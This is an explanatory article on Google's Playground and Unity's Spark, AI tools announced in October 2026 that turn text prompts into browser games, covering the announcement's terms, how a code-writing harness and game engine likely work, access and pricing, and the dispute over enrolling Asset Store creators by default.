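# Google Playground and Unity Spark: the AI game-making platform announced in October 2026

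## What Google and Unity announced, and what has been delivered

Playground is an experimental Google website where people make video games by describing them in ordinary words, then play and share them. Google opened it to adults in the United States on 7 October 2026. The same day, Google announced a partnership with Unity, an American company that makes one of the most widely used tools for building games. Unity's part is Unity Spark, a more advanced browser tool that also takes written prompts and runs on Unity's own game software. Spark was not ready in October, but by 2 December it was in closed beta, a test version open only to people Unity admits.

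### What a game engine does

When a player presses a button to make a character jump, the program has to register the button, give the character an upward speed, reduce that speed to simulate gravity, check whether the character's feet have met a platform, choose the right frame of animation, move the camera, play a sound and redraw the picture. It repeats this work for each new picture, so at 60 pictures a second it has less than 17 milliseconds each time.

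Very little of this is specific to one game. A game engine is software that supplies the common parts, such as graphics, physics, sound and input, so a studio can focus on what makes its game different. Unity's engine has an editor, where people build a game, and a runtime, which runs the finished game on the player's phone, computer or console.

Even with an engine, developers have to decide on the rules of a game and code them, make or buy the assets (character models, textures, animations and sounds), and arrange those assets into levels. They then have to test the game, fix it, build a separate version for each kind of device, and release it through a shop or website. This can take one person weeks or months for a small game, and hundreds of people years for a large one. Google and Unity are trying to let users do most of the coding, and much of the assembly, by talking to an AI.

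Unity had been arguing about this division of labour earlier in the year. In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, a demonstration of a world model, which is an AI model that generates an interactive scene as the player moves, without conventional game code. Shares in several game companies fell, including Unity's. Unity's chief executive, Matt Bromberg, answered that Genie's outputs were "unsuitable on their own for games that require consistent, repeatable player experiences", as quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets*. Inside Unity's engine, he said, creators define the physics, the game's logic and the networking, so that a game behaves the same way on every device and in every session. Bromberg was defending his company's share price, but his technical point is fair, because if three coins are supposed to open a gate, the player needs the gate to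 open every time.

The two companies had also worked together before. An earlier joint release, Google Cloud's *Unity and Google Deepen Collaboration to Accelerate Game Developer Success* (2023), said that Unity would offer multiplayer hosting and voice and text chat through Google's cloud marketplace, and that Google's advertisers could bid for space in games that use Unity's advertising system. That deal provided services for studios that already made games, while the 2026 partnership is for people who do not.

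### The joint release of 7 October

The companies published their announcement in English as *Google and Unity Partner on New AI Gaming Platform* (2026). The Japanese version, Unity Japan's *Google と Unity が新しい AI ゲームプラットフォームで提携* (2026), is more useful for checking the exact terms because it includes the footnote on countries and the legal notice at the end.

Google and Unity announced a strategic partnership on a new, integrated gaming platform, which they planned to provide before the end of the year. They said they both believe AI can open game-making to anyone with an idea for a game. Google contributes its AI research and the reach of products that billions of people use, while Unity contributes its engine and its experience of how games are built. They intend to make creation tools that anyone can use right away, AI designed for interactive play, and a platform that includes community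 features from the start.

The companies did not disclose any commercial terms in the announcement, including who pays whom, how they would divide any revenue, how long the arrangement lasts or whether it is exclusive.

Playground, the core of the partnership, is an experimental platform on which users aged 18 and over generate and customise playable games from prompts, without coding. Google's *Introducing Playground* (Karimzadehgan, 2026) also calls it "experimental". Unity Spark is to be an expanded creation environment built on Playground. Playground with Spark would keep the simple interface and add professional-level game mechanics, high-quality 3D and the flexibility of the Unity runtime.

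In the same passage, the companies call Spark an entirely new product that they are developing from scratch for a new generation of creators. This is a little hard to reconcile with calling it an extension of Playground. The version Unity had running by December looks more like a new product, because it has its own website, requires a Unity account, and can publish games to Unity's own site as well as to Playground.

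The intended user is also somewhat unclear. *Spark and Playground* (Steininger, 2026) described Google's product as a general platform and Unity's as a tool for enthusiasts. In a blog post quoted at length in *Google Playground and Unity Spark* (Takahashi, 2026), Bromberg pitched Spark more widely, at people with no experience of Unity or game development. But he wrote that Spark "isn't about 'one-shotting'", meaning getting a complete game out of a single request. He wanted people to make something worth polishing.

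Slashdot's *Google, Unity Launch Platform To Create Video Games From Prompts* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that creators will be able to build "immersive, superlative experiences" with a simple text prompt. In the full Japanese text of the release, creators *start* from a simple text prompt and eventually work their way up to such an experience. This is a considerably weaker promise, and it is the version that agrees with Bromberg's remark.

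The rest of the announcement covers distribution and community. Google promises to show outstanding Playground games across its own network, partly to encourage their makers to try Spark's more advanced tools. Users are to sign in with a Google Play Games profile and have leaderboards, multiplayer matchmaking and community features from launch. The announcement ends with a notice, routine for listed American companies, that statements about Unity's plans are forward-looking, that actual results may differ materially, and that Unity accepts no duty to update the statements beyond what the law requires. The phrase "later this year" therefore described a plan rather than a guarantee.

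### What opened that day and what did not

Playground was already open when the companies announced the integrated platform, which joins it to Unity Spark and was due later in 2026. Some readers thought Playground itself would arrive later that year, an easy mistake because the release calls both of them platforms. Takahashi's article, like the release, begins with the integrated platform "coming later this year", so a reader who stopped there would not have learned that Playground was open.

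On the first day, users had to be at least 18. A footnote in Unity Japan's release restricts Playground to the United States as of 7 October. Mobilegamer.biz's *Google reveals Playground, its AI-powered game-making platform* (2026) reports the same age limit and country, and adds that Google gave no details of launches elsewhere.

Accounts differ on whether users also had to pay. Silva, in *Google announces Playground AI for prompt-based game creation*, reported that Playground was open to American adults who subscribed to Google One, Google's subscription package. Mobilegamer.biz reported that the site was live for American adults generally, and that access for Google One subscribers would follow "soon". The joint release lists age and country requirements but no subscription requirement, which favours Mobilegamer.biz's account. But companies sometimes leave such details out of press releases,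 and it is unclear why Google One subscribers would have to wait if all American adults already had access. Google may have meant subscribers abroad.

### "Millions" or "tens of millions" of creators

In the English release, the companies expect the partnership to put game creation "in the hands of millions of new creators" and to bring new experiences to "billions of players worldwide". The Japanese text gives the same figures.

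On the same day, the headline of MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Playground,' Brings AI Gaming To 'Tens Of Millions' Creators* (2026) gave a bigger number, "Tens Of Millions," in quotation marks but without naming a speaker. An executive may well have said it, but the phrase is not in the joint release, so it would be wrong to cite it as the companies' shared target.

The two phrases may refer to different groups of people. The release refers to *new* creators, which presumably excludes people who already make games with Unity, while the headline refers to creators of any kind. Neither phrase includes a deadline. Neither defines "creator" either, so it is unclear whether someone who types one prompt, plays the result for a minute and never returns would count.

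In the release, the forecast covers the whole initiative, which combines Google's AI and reach with Unity's expertise. The Bloomberg report says the initiative is "called Playground", which makes the forecast seem to apply to the website that opened in October. That website cannot have billions of players on its present terms, because it is limited to adults in the United States, who number fewer than 300 million.

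### From the announcement to the closed beta

The public record between October and December is short.

- **7 October 2026.** Google and Unity announce the partnership, and Google opens Playground to adults in the United States. Unity Spark is in testing, with a closed beta "coming soon", according to Mobilegamer.biz.
- **17 November 2026.** Kerr (2026), in *Unity acquires low-poly asset creator Synty Studios*, reports that Unity has bought a maker of ready-made game art to supply Spark. "Low-poly" models consist of relatively few flat surfaces, which gives them a simple look. Synty had produced more than 70,000 assets since 2014.
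- **2 December 2026.** Spark is in closed beta, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity Spark, the firm’s AI game-making tool, is now in closed beta* (2026). The article has no starting date for the test, so 2 December is the latest day on which it can have begun.

Under the December arrangements, people in the United States can reach Spark through Playground, and others can request access on Unity's website. However, the beta is invite-only, and it is unclear whether existing Playground users in the United States get in automatically or still have to wait for an invitation.

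Someone in Japan or Germany may now be able to use Unity's more advanced tool but not Google's simpler one. The separate route for users outside the United States also suggests that Playground had not opened to more countries since October, and Google does not appear to have announced any new country or a lower age limit since then.

Set against the statements of 7 October, the position in early December was as follows.

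| What the companies announced | Date they gave | Position by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playground for users aged 18 and over | 7 October | Open in the United States since that day |
| Leaderboards and multiplayer on Playground | From the start of service | Available for certain genres |
| Closed beta of Unity Spark | "Soon" | Running |
| Integrated platform with Unity Spark | Later in 2026 | Working in test form, for admitted users |
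| Access for Google One subscribers | "Soon" | Unclear, since reports of the original terms conflict |
| Promotion of the best games across Google's network | None | No date |
| Playground outside the United States | None | No date |
| Millions of new creators, billions of players | None | No date |

Whether the companies have kept their main promise depends on whether a closed beta is enough to "provide" the platform. A person can already make a game in Spark with a Unity account and publish it on Playground with a Google account. But with four weeks of 2026 left, the platform was not yet open to "anyone with an idea for a game." If the companies don't open it more widely before the year ends, they will have met their deadline only in the sense that some people were using the product by then.

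## How Playground turns a description into a game

Making a game in Playground starts in a chat window. On the product page, Google Labs' *Playground*, Google invites users to pick a popular genre, such as trivia, racing or tower defence (in which the player builds defences against waves of enemies), or to create a game from scratch. Users can also edit a starter prompt, which is a ready-written description. Silva lists guided templates as another option.

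Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest experiment lets you build games with just an idea* that the user describes the idea, the art style and the mechanics (the rules and what the player can do). The game can be 2D or 3D, and in some genres the user can choose between single-player and multiplayer. Playground then produces what Gangwar calls "a playable demo", which the user tries out in the browser and changes with further prompts.

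Google Labs promises a custom game "in minutes". Google labels its videos of the process "Screen images simulated", so they can't be used to check this. The eight sample games on the same page give a better idea of what people make. They include a platform game with a speedrun mode, a 3D spelling game, a game about stacking skyscrapers, and a turn-based tank battle with three tanks on each side. All eight are labeled single-player, so the computer presumably controls the opposing team in the tank battle.

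### An illustration: three coins and a gate

Suppose a user asks Playground for a small 2D platform game, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. She wants a single-player game with pixel art and quiet music, where a fox crosses a snowy forest, collects three coins and leaves through a gate. This example is invented, but Playground accepts these kinds of request.

She left many details unspecified, such as how high the fox jumps, how far apart the ledges are, and what happens if the fox falls between them, so Playground has to guess. In the version she gets back, the fox runs and jumps properly and the coins vanish when it touches them, but the gate opens even if the fox has no coins. That is a fair reading of her prompt, since she never said the coins were for anything.

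**Round two: a rule.** She asks for the gate to stay shut until the fox has all three coins. The game now needs a number that goes up by one with each coin, and a check on that number when the fox reaches the gate. In simplified form:

```
when the fox touches a coin:   coins = coins + 1, remove the coin
when the fox touches the gate: if coins = 3, finish the level
```

She plays again and can't finish, because the third coin is on a ledge three blocks up and the fox can't jump that high. The coin was out of reach from the start, but that didn't matter while the gate opened for everyone.

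In the third round, she changes the physics by asking for a double jump (a second jump in mid-air), which is also Silva's example of a follow-up prompt. A jump's height is the starting speed squared divided by twice the gravity. If the fox leaves the ground at 10 blocks per second and gravity slows it by 25 blocks per second every second, it rises 100 ÷ 50 = 2 blocks. A second jump with the same upward speed, started at the top of the first, would take it to 4 blocks, high enough to get the coin.

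Halving gravity would also give a 4-block jump, but every jump would last twice as long, and the fox would easily clear gaps that were meant to be difficult. A user who asks only for "higher jumps" might get either change.

For the double jump, the program also has to count the jumps since the fox last stood on something, allow two, and set the count back to zero on landing. If the code leaves out that last step, the fox can jump only twice in the whole game.

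In the fourth and final round, she asks for a desert at night, with a lizard instead of the fox. The rules can stay the same, but the pictures and probably the music have to change. Games usually detect contact using an invisible box around the character, and a lizard is longer and lower than a fox. If the box keeps its old shape, the lizard will bump into ledges that it doesn't appear to touch.

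The user does not need to read code for any of this, but she does need to play the game attentively and describe what is wrong. A specific prompt such as "the gate opens too early" is much more useful than a vague one such as "make it better".

### The three models and the harness

Li (2026) reports in *Google Labs announces 'Playground' for prompt-based game creation* that Playground uses three Google AI models (Gemini, Nano Banana and Lyria) with a "custom harness to make game creation more accessible". A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, instructions and checks for a particular job.

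Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, makes the models. According to its *Nano Banana* page, Gemini is for building "intelligent agents", Nano Banana creates and edits images, and Lyria generates music and audio. For the fox game, Gemini would probably interpret the prompts and write the program, Nano Banana would draw the fox and the forest, and Lyria would supply the quiet music. This is an inference from what the models do, but few other arrangements would make sense.

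"No coding required" only means that the user writes no code. Three facts suggest that Playground itself writes ordinary program code. Its games run in a browser on a phone or laptop, as programs written for the web do. Some have leaderboards, which need an exact score. And Li's list of models does not include Genie, Google's world model, which would be the obvious alternative.

The list may also explain why the tank game on Google's product page has "solid polygon tanks". Nano Banana makes flat images, while a 3D game needs solid shapes that the player can view from any side. A program can build simple solids, such as boxes and wedges, from a few lines of code, but it can't easily build a convincing horse that way. The plan to bring in high-quality 3D through Unity Spark and the Unity runtime also fits this limit.

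The harness is harder to describe from outside. A harness for making games might contain:

- written instructions on how to structure a game and which code libraries to use;
- working templates for common genres, which the model adapts instead of starting from nothing;
- tools for requesting a picture or a piece of music and putting it in the right place;
- a private browser in which the model can run the game before the user gets it.

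Google's phrase could describe any of these. Playground supports multiplayer only in certain genres, which is weak evidence that it uses templates. In a multiplayer game, the players' devices have to agree about where everyone is, even though messages between them can arrive late or go missing. This is difficult to program afresh for each game, and much easier if engineers have written and tested the networking once for a genre such as racing or quizzes.

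People were already making games with language models before Playground opened. In August, Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reported that gamers were posting videos of playable demos made this way, many resembling popular shooters such as *Call of Duty*. Playground packages this ability for people who wouldn't know what to do with code files, and gives them somewhere to put their games.

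### Writing, running and repairing code

A language model can write a small game in one go, but a program of several hundred lines is unlikely to be right the first time. Coding agents, AI models that can use tools as well as produce text, therefore work in a loop. Playground probably does something similar, but the steps below describe the general method, not Google's system.

1. The harness combines the user's prompt with its own instructions, and with the existing code if there is any, and sends all of it to the model.
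2. The model plans the game and writes the code. It also requests any pictures and sounds.
3. The harness runs the program in an isolated environment, where a faulty game can't damage anything else.
4. If the program crashes, the computer produces an error message, which usually names the faulty line. The harness passes this message back to the model.
5. The model changes the code, and the harness runs it again.
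6. Once the program runs, the harness can test it by simulating button presses, reading values such as the number of coins, or taking screenshots for the model to examine.
7. The loop ends when the game passes its tests or the system reaches a limit on time or cost. The user then gets the game.

This works best on bugs that produce an error message. Suppose the model names the coin counter `coins` in one place and `coinCount` in another. The browser stops with an error that `coinCount` is not defined, which is easy to fix.

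The gate that opened too early is harder to catch. The program ran as written, so there was no error. To catch the fault, the harness would need a test that walks the fox to the gate with no coins and checks that the level continues. A person or a model has to think of that test, which requires knowing what the user wanted. If the model misread the prompt when it wrote the game, it may well repeat the mistake in the test, and the game will pass.

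Visual faults need another kind of check. The lizard's badly shaped contact box causes no crash and may not show in a single screenshot, because the fault appears only when the lizard moves towards a ledge and stops short. To catch it, a model would have to compare several screenshots in sequence, or compare the size of the drawing with the size of the box.

An automated player can check that a level can be finished and measure how long that takes, but a level that can be finished may still be tedious. Only the user can reliably judge whether a game is fun, which is a good reason for Playground to give people a demo early and let them revise it.

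Repairs can also break other parts of the game. In the fox game, the jump affects which ledges the fox can reach, and therefore which coins it can collect and whether the gate opens. Changing one number can make the level impossible or let the player skip most of it. Games with more rules have more of these connections, so the harness should repeat more old tests after each change. Changes may therefore go less smoothly late in a long conversation than in the first few rounds.

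### How this differs from a world model

Mobilegamer.biz presented Playground as a follow-up to Project Genie, Google's January 2026 demonstration. The two share some components. MediaPost lists Gemini and a version of Nano Banana in Project Genie too. But Project Genie produces its interactive scene with Genie 3, a world model, which makes it a very different kind of product.

In a coded game, the computer stores the situation as a set of exact values, called the game's state. For the fox, this might be a position, a speed, the number of coins and whether the gate is open. Sixty times a second or so, the program does two things:

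```
new state = rules(old state, button pressed)
picture   = draw(new state)
```

The game draws the picture from values it stores. If the fox turns its back on the gate and runs to the other end of the forest, the gate disappears from the screen, but the value that records whether it is open does not change.

A world model has no separate rules or drawing step. Having learned from examples how scenes change, it produces the next picture from the recent past and the player's latest action:

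```
next picture = a likely continuation of (recent pictures, action)
```

The "recent pictures" may be data computed from them, but that data need not include a separate number for coins. If the fox has collected two coins, the model has to preserve that fact in whatever it retains of the earlier scene.

According to TechSpot, an early version of Project Genie generated video at about 24 frames per second, reset each world after about 60 seconds, and kept its visual memory for only a couple of minutes. Sessions ended before reaching the memory limit, but that limit would matter a great deal in an hour-long game. Google may have raised these limits since.

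Small errors are a problem even before the memory runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that a world model has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each picture of losing track of whether the gate is open. At 24 pictures a second, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 13% over a 60-second session (1,440 pictures) and about 76% over ten minutes. Real errors would not be this regular, but the calculation shows why a scene can look excellent for a minute and still be a poor basis for a long game.

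Code also has faults, but it repeats them consistently. A gate that opens too early will do so on every visit, so the user can report it and the model can change the line responsible, which fixes the gate for everybody. Most of the unpredictability arises when the game is made, since the same prompt may produce two quite different programs. Once Playground has saved a program, its rules stay fixed until someone edits it.

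Exact state is also useful for other features. To save the fox's progress, the program only has to record a few numbers and load them later. A leaderboard can compare scores because each score is a number that the rules produced. In a multiplayer game, the devices can send each other positions and scores instead of whole pictures. Developers could add these features to a world model, but they would also have to keep a conventional record of the state and make sure the pictures matched it.

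A world model, however, can respond to things that nobody planned. In the coded game, the fox stops at the edge of the level because there is nothing beyond it. In a world model it could keep walking, and the model would generate more forest, a frozen lake, or a village. If the player tries to kick the snow, a coded game does nothing unless its code includes kicking, but a world model may produce a plausible spray of snow. Nobody has to make the trees as separate assets, either. These traits make world models useful for exploring a place or trying out the mood of a setting, and MediaPost also mentions robotics and historical scenes as uses.

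A world model probably also costs more to run than a coded game, because it has to do heavy computation for every second of play. A coded game needs the AI while the user is making it, and afterwards the player's own phone or laptop can do most of the computing. This may partly explain why access differs. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google was opening the prototype to American subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its top plan. That plan cost $250 a month until Google cut the price to $200, according to Android Central's *The Google AI Pro plan just got a quiet downgrade*. Playground games, by contrast, were available to American adults in general from the first day.

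### Who can create, and how much

Playing games and making them have different requirements, so the first reports conflicted on whether users had to pay for Google One. Gangwar reported that all eligible adults could open the site and play, but that access to creation was "rolling out in tiers based on users' Google One membership".

Most likely, people could play without a subscription but needed Google One membership to create games at launch. This is consistent with the notice on Google's product page, "Subscription may be required", which would be odd if creating were free for everyone or if everyone had to pay. It is still unclear whether Google will eventually let non-subscribers create games, since the notice neither rules this out nor promises it.

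On 7 October, American adults could play games on Playground, but only some of them could make games, although the companies talk of opening game-making to anyone with an idea.

It is also unclear which subscription a creator needs. Google One covers several paid plans, and only "select" ones include upgrades to Google's AI services, according to its support page on Gemini limits. The cheapest AI plan costs $5 a month (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's $5 AI plan is now even more tempting*). Android Central lists the Pro plan at $20 and the two versions of Ultra at $100 and $200. Gangwar's "tiers" could mean that subscribers to the more expensive plans got access first, can create more, or both.

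Once admitted, creators also have a weekly token allowance, which limits how much they can create. The product page does not give the size of the allowance or how many tokens a typical game uses.

Language models process text in fragments called tokens, each often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies commonly measure use by counting them. Playground's weekly tokens may be the same unit, or they may be credits that Google calls tokens. Either kind of limit suits game-making better than a limit on the number of prompts, because prompts vary so much in how much work they require. Android Central reported that the Pro plan had already replaced fixed limits on Gemini messages with a quota of credits, and that complex requests could use up a large part of it.

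A game with 2,000 lines of code, at about 10 tokens a line, has about 20,000 tokens. If the model reads all of them before making a change, and again for each of three repairs, it reads about 80,000 tokens, possibly to alter a single line. A good harness would reduce this by sending only the relevant parts of the code. But under any allowance based on the amount of computing, a change to a large game will tend to use more of the allowance than the same change to a small one, and users may run short just as their games become worth improving.

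## How Unity Spark adds a game engine and ready-made art

A large game can be easier to change if the AI writes less of it. Unity Spark should have this advantage over Playground because it starts with Unity's game engine and the Unity Asset Store, a marketplace where artists and programmers sell or give away assets.

### What the engine adds

The Unity runtime already contains much of the code that detailed 3D and complicated mechanics need.

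In Unity's engine, a game consists of objects, and each object has components that determine what it can do. If the fox game from the Playground example moved to 3D, the fox might have these:

```
Fox
  Transform    position, rotation and size
  Rigidbody    mass, and whether gravity applies
  Collider     the invisible shape that detects contact
  Animator     which movement to show: run, jump, land
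  Script       the rules particular to this game
```

Spark presumably builds games from the same kinds of parts, since it uses the same runtime. The AI then has to choose suitable values and write the script for the coins and the gate. The engine supplies the code for falling, collisions, shadows and animation, which developers have already used in many games.

If this common code would have taken up 1,500 of the game's 2,000 lines, then at 10 tokens a line, the model would have to read 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000 before making a change. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the model also has to read the components' settings.

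An engine also makes some requests much easier to carry out. For example, on a snowy hill with a 30-degree slope, the fox slides down unless the coefficient of friction between it and the snow is at least tan 30°, or about 0.58. An engine does this calculation for every object and slope, and has a friction setting for each surface. If the user asks for an icy hill, the AI can lower the hill's setting from 0.6 to 0.1, so the fox slides. Without an engine, the AI might have to write the physics of slopes first.

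None of this helps if the AI misunderstands the prompt. If it leaves out the rule about the coins, the gate will open too early in Spark as well.

The engine also makes the game larger. A browser must download the runtime, models, textures and sounds before the player can start. A 40-megabyte game takes 16 seconds to download on a 20-megabit-per-second connection, which is a long wait for someone who clicked out of curiosity. A simple 2D game in Playground could start much sooner.

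### Editing a game together

Early reports also said that several people could edit a Spark game at once and see each other's changes in real time. The evidence for this is thin. In the post that Takahashi quotes, Bromberg described Spark as a way for people to "come together to make and share games", which could mean shared editing or just publishing. Unity Japan's release promises matchmaking for people who want to play together but does not mention editing together. Mobilegamer.biz's December report on the closed beta does not mention shared editing either.

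Shared editing is harder when an AI makes some of the changes. In a text document, each change is small and reaches the other editors almost immediately. In Spark, one person might ask the AI for a taller gate, and during the minute that takes, a friend might move the gate to the other end of the forest. If the AI started from the old version and saves the whole gate, the gate will jump back to where it was.

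The software can avoid this by saving only the value that the AI changed, here the height, or by locking the gate until the AI has finished. Locking is safer when a prompt affects many objects, but the friend may then have to wait to edit most of the game.

### From a prompt to a published game

A new user needs a Unity account, called a Unity ID, and an invitation while the beta is closed. The Spark editor opens in a web browser on a desktop or laptop computer. Like Playground, Spark requires no coding. Users build a game through a series of prompts, using characters, environments, effects and sounds from the Asset Store.

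Mobilegamer.biz reports that when she is happy with the game, she can publish it to Playground or to Unity Play, Unity's own site for browser games. Publishing to Playground also requires a Google account. Other people can then play the game in a browser on a phone or computer without downloading a file. Unity Play is probably more useful for a creator outside the United States, because her friends may not be able to open Playground.

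Unity has a practical reason to keep the editor off phones. Users have to view a 3D scene from several angles, select small objects and type fairly long prompts, which is awkward on a small screen. The editor may also have to keep more art in memory than the finished game does.

A creator who builds and tests a game with a keyboard may forget that phone players have no space bar for jumping. On a phone, the game needs on-screen buttons, text large enough to read, and graphics that the phone can draw quickly. Spark may add some of this automatically, but a careful creator would still try the game on a phone before publishing it.

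It is less clear what happens to a game already made in Playground. Playground games are probably ordinary web programs, while Spark games run on Unity. An AI moving the fox game to Spark would have to read the old code and rebuild the game from Unity's components. It could keep the rules and level layout fairly easily, but it would need to retune the jump, since two physics systems rarely produce exactly the same movement.

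Bromberg says Unity made Spark for people who have put a thousand hours into one kind of game and "know exactly what's missing". Plunkett (2026) mocks this statement in *Unity's New AI Thing Is A Soulless Joke*, but Bromberg has a point about experience. Someone who has played racing games for a thousand hours can tell that a car grips too well in the corners, and this is a much better prompt than "make the driving more fun". How useful Spark is to her depends on how finely she can adjust the grip, and on whether the AI leaves everything else alone when she does.

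### The limits on a Spark game

According to early reports, users could not export a Spark game to Unity's desktop editor or sell it, and Spark would use AI models from several providers.

The December report gives no sign that Unity has lifted the limit on export. It says that people can play a Spark game with "no download or file export required", but this describes a convenience for players and doesn't address whether creators can take their projects elsewhere.

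Unity's game development page lists Spark separately from the company's engine. Unity advertises more than 20 platforms for games made with the engine, while Spark games play in desktop and mobile browsers. A creator who wanted to release a popular Spark game on a console might therefore have to rebuild it in the desktop editor, even though both versions would use Unity's technology.

The art may explain this restriction, which seems odd for a company that wants beginners to become serious developers. A full export would give the user the original models, textures and animations, the same files that sellers offer in the Asset Store. Players of the finished game get a packed version that is less convenient to reuse. If Unity allowed export, it would have to charge the user for the originals, remove them, or settle with the sellers some other way.

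The restriction on selling games still seems to be in place. Both publishing routes in the December report lead to websites where people play in the browser, and the report does not mention a way to charge them. A hobbyist may not mind, but this matters more to someone who spends months polishing a game, which Bromberg says he wants people to do.

Spark uses several AI providers by choice. This distinguishes it from Playground, which uses three of Google's own models, and means that Unity's partnership with Google does not tie it to Google's AI. The beta report does not name Spark's models, so the October statement still needs confirmation, though it would fit Unity's recent practice. In *Unity's AI tools in beta*, Unity explains that Muse, an older AI product it has since dropped, relied on Unity's own models, while the newer tools in its professional editor work with models from other companies.

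With several providers, Unity can use one model for code and another for describing a scene, or switch to a cheaper one when prices fall. The same prompt may then start to give different results, but games the user has already saved should not change.

### Unity's AI tools for professionals

Unity Spark is easy to confuse with Unity AI, a separate set of AI products for the desktop editor that professional developers use.

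Unity is partly responsible for the confusion. Early in 2026, Bromberg told investors that an upgraded Unity AI would enter beta in March and generate full casual games from a simple text prompt, with no coding, according to Creative Bloq's *Unity AI will let you build entire games with just words*. That description comes close to Spark, but by October he was saying that Spark was not about getting a whole game from one request. The two statements concern different products, but the later one gives beginners a better idea of the work involved.

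The Unity AI beta that followed was open, unlike Spark's. It has three main parts, which appear below beside Spark.

| Tool | Where people use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unity Spark | A desktop browser | Makes browser games from prompts, without coding |
| AI Assistant | A chat panel in the desktop editor | Writes code, builds scenes and answers questions about a project |
| AI Gateway | The desktop editor | Connects a developer's preferred AI tool, such as Claude or GPT |
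| MCP server | An outside coding program | Lets an AI agent read a Unity project before changing it |

MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a common method for connecting AI models to other software. Unity also provides a command-line interface, which lets developers control Unity by typing commands, and an official plugin for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Grok.

These tools are for users who have a Unity project on their own computer. They require Unity 6 or later, and access depends on the user's subscription and AI credits, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Unity launches open beta for Unity AI game development tools*. The user's organisation can also turn the features off for everyone in it.

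The biggest difference is that a developer who asks the AI Assistant for a double jump gets a change to a project she controls. She can read the code, correct it by hand, replace the fox, and build versions for a phone and a console. Spark gives her a playable game much sooner, without her having to learn the editor, but she is limited to the actions and publishing routes that Unity offers. If the AI can't get the jump right after five prompts, she may have no other way to fix it.

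### Why choosing art differs from generating it

Bromberg wrote that with Spark, it "all begins with the game art", and that users can build with thousands of assets from the store. Unity pitches Spark to beginners on art that people have already made, although PocketGamer.biz reports that the company's AI tools for professionals can generate assets.

A 3D character is difficult to generate well because it needs much more than a good appearance. The fox has a mesh, which is a surface made of triangles, and textures, which are the pictures that cover it. To move, it also needs a rig, which is a skeleton of invisible bones that pull the surface with them. Each point on the surface follows one or more bones in fixed proportions.

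A point near the fox's knee might follow the upper leg by 60% and the lower leg by 40%. When the lower leg swings back and the upper leg stays still, the point would move 10 centimetres if it followed only the lower leg. Instead it moves 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 centimetres, and the knee bends smoothly. If the proportions are wrong, the leg may pinch or stretch, so an AI could produce a fox that looks perfect standing still but deforms when it runs.

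An artist has usually dealt with these problems in a finished asset. The AI still has to find a suitable fox, put it in the scene at the right size, and connect its running and jumping animations to the player's buttons. It can do much of this from a description of the asset. Indie Tooling's *Unity and Unreal now let AI agents into your asset library* (2026) describes an experimental Asset Library for Unity's professional editor, which can pull a single asset out of a larger pack. A screenshot in the article shows the entry for a cartoon dog, which lists its category, the number of files, triangles and bones, and whether it has a rig. Spark may or may not use this library, but its AI needs the same kind of information.

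The number of triangles matters especially on a phone. A forest of 200 trees with 50,000 triangles each has 10 million triangles, and the phone may have to redraw them 60 times a second. At 500 triangles a tree, the forest has only 100,000. Engines can simplify distant trees, but starting with simpler ones is easier.

Ready-made art has its own drawbacks:

- The store may have no fox in the right style, or a fox that can run but has no jumping animation.
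- Assets by different artists may clash. A cartoon fox looks out of place in front of a realistic gate, even if both are excellent.
- Many users will choose the same popular assets, so their games will look alike.

Generated art can fit an unusual request more closely, since the Asset Store is unlikely to have, for example, a fox made of teapots. For a normal fox in a normal forest, choosing an existing model is probably more reliable, and it uses less computing than generating a new one for each game.

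Unity's purchase of Synty Studios in November addresses the problem of clashing styles, because Synty's art has a common look. Synty, which started in New Zealand, makes simple 3D models for several engines and for film and television. Kerr reports that developers have used its art in games such as *Dispatch* and *Tabletop Tavern*. The models have relatively few triangles, which suits games that have to run in a phone's browser. Unity plans to connect Synty's whole library of 70,000 assets to Spark. That is more than the "thousands" Bromberg mentioned in October, although the two figures may count packs and single models differently.

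Unity lets sellers offer AI-generated art in the Asset Store if they disclose it in the listing and the work meets Unity's standards, according to its *Can I publish and sell content generated with AI*. Bromberg's description, "artist-created", is therefore strictly true only if Spark excludes those listings and sellers label them honestly.

### The dispute over default enrolment

Kerr (2026) reported on 12 October, in *Unity opting Asset Store creators into new generative AI platform by default*, that Unity was making many Asset Store assets available to Spark users by default. Sellers who objected had to opt out manually by excluding individual assets or packages.

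Luka Lescuyer, who developed the game *Squeakross: Home Squeak*, raised the alarm on Bluesky. Kerr quotes another creator who was firmly against AI and would never use Spark: "I am not okay with them using my assets for this." Better payment would not satisfy creators who object to contributing to an AI product at all, and not only to the procedure.

In a post on 7 October, Bromberg told Spark's future users that they could build with assets "made by our community". It is unclear how much notice Unity gave that community, or how fully it explained the arrangement to sellers.

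Opting out isn't much work for an attentive seller. At a minute per package, someone with 60 packages would need an hour. But sellers first have to know about the change, and many people who uploaded an asset years ago no longer follow Unity's news. Their work goes into Spark by default, even though they never made a decision, whereas an opt-in system would keep it out.

There is a reasonable case for Unity's choice. Sellers put their work in the store for others to use in games, and they do not approve each buyer or game. A developer can already buy a fox from the store and use an AI agent to write the code around it. Spark also needs a broad selection from the start, and few sellers would have signed up for a product they had not seen.

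These arguments would be more convincing if inclusion in Spark were like an ordinary sale. A customer who buys the fox from the store gets it on terms the seller knew when she uploaded it, whereas Spark uses the fox to make Unity's own product more attractive, and the seller may see that product as a threat to her living. Unity could have asked active sellers for permission and started with a smaller library. With the 70,000 Synty assets, it could probably have built a large one without enrolling anyone by default, although it did not yet own them in October.

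#### Payment

How sellers earn money from Spark is unclear, but it affects how fair the default is. The Asset Store sells many assets in packs, but a Spark game may need only one item from a pack. Suppose a pack of 100 forest models costs $50 and the fox game uses one tree. If the user had to buy the pack, she would pay $50 for a tree in a game she cannot sell. If Unity paid the seller for the tree's share of the pack, the seller would earn 50 cents, before any commission. Unity could also pay the seller each time a creator publishes a game with the tree, or each time someone plays it.

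Each method rewards something different. Payment by use might favour rocks and trees, which nearly every outdoor game needs, over an elaborate dragon that took an artist three months to make. It also makes sellers' earnings depend heavily on the AI that picks the assets. If the AI usually suggests the same tree, that tree's seller will earn far more than another whose tree is just as good.

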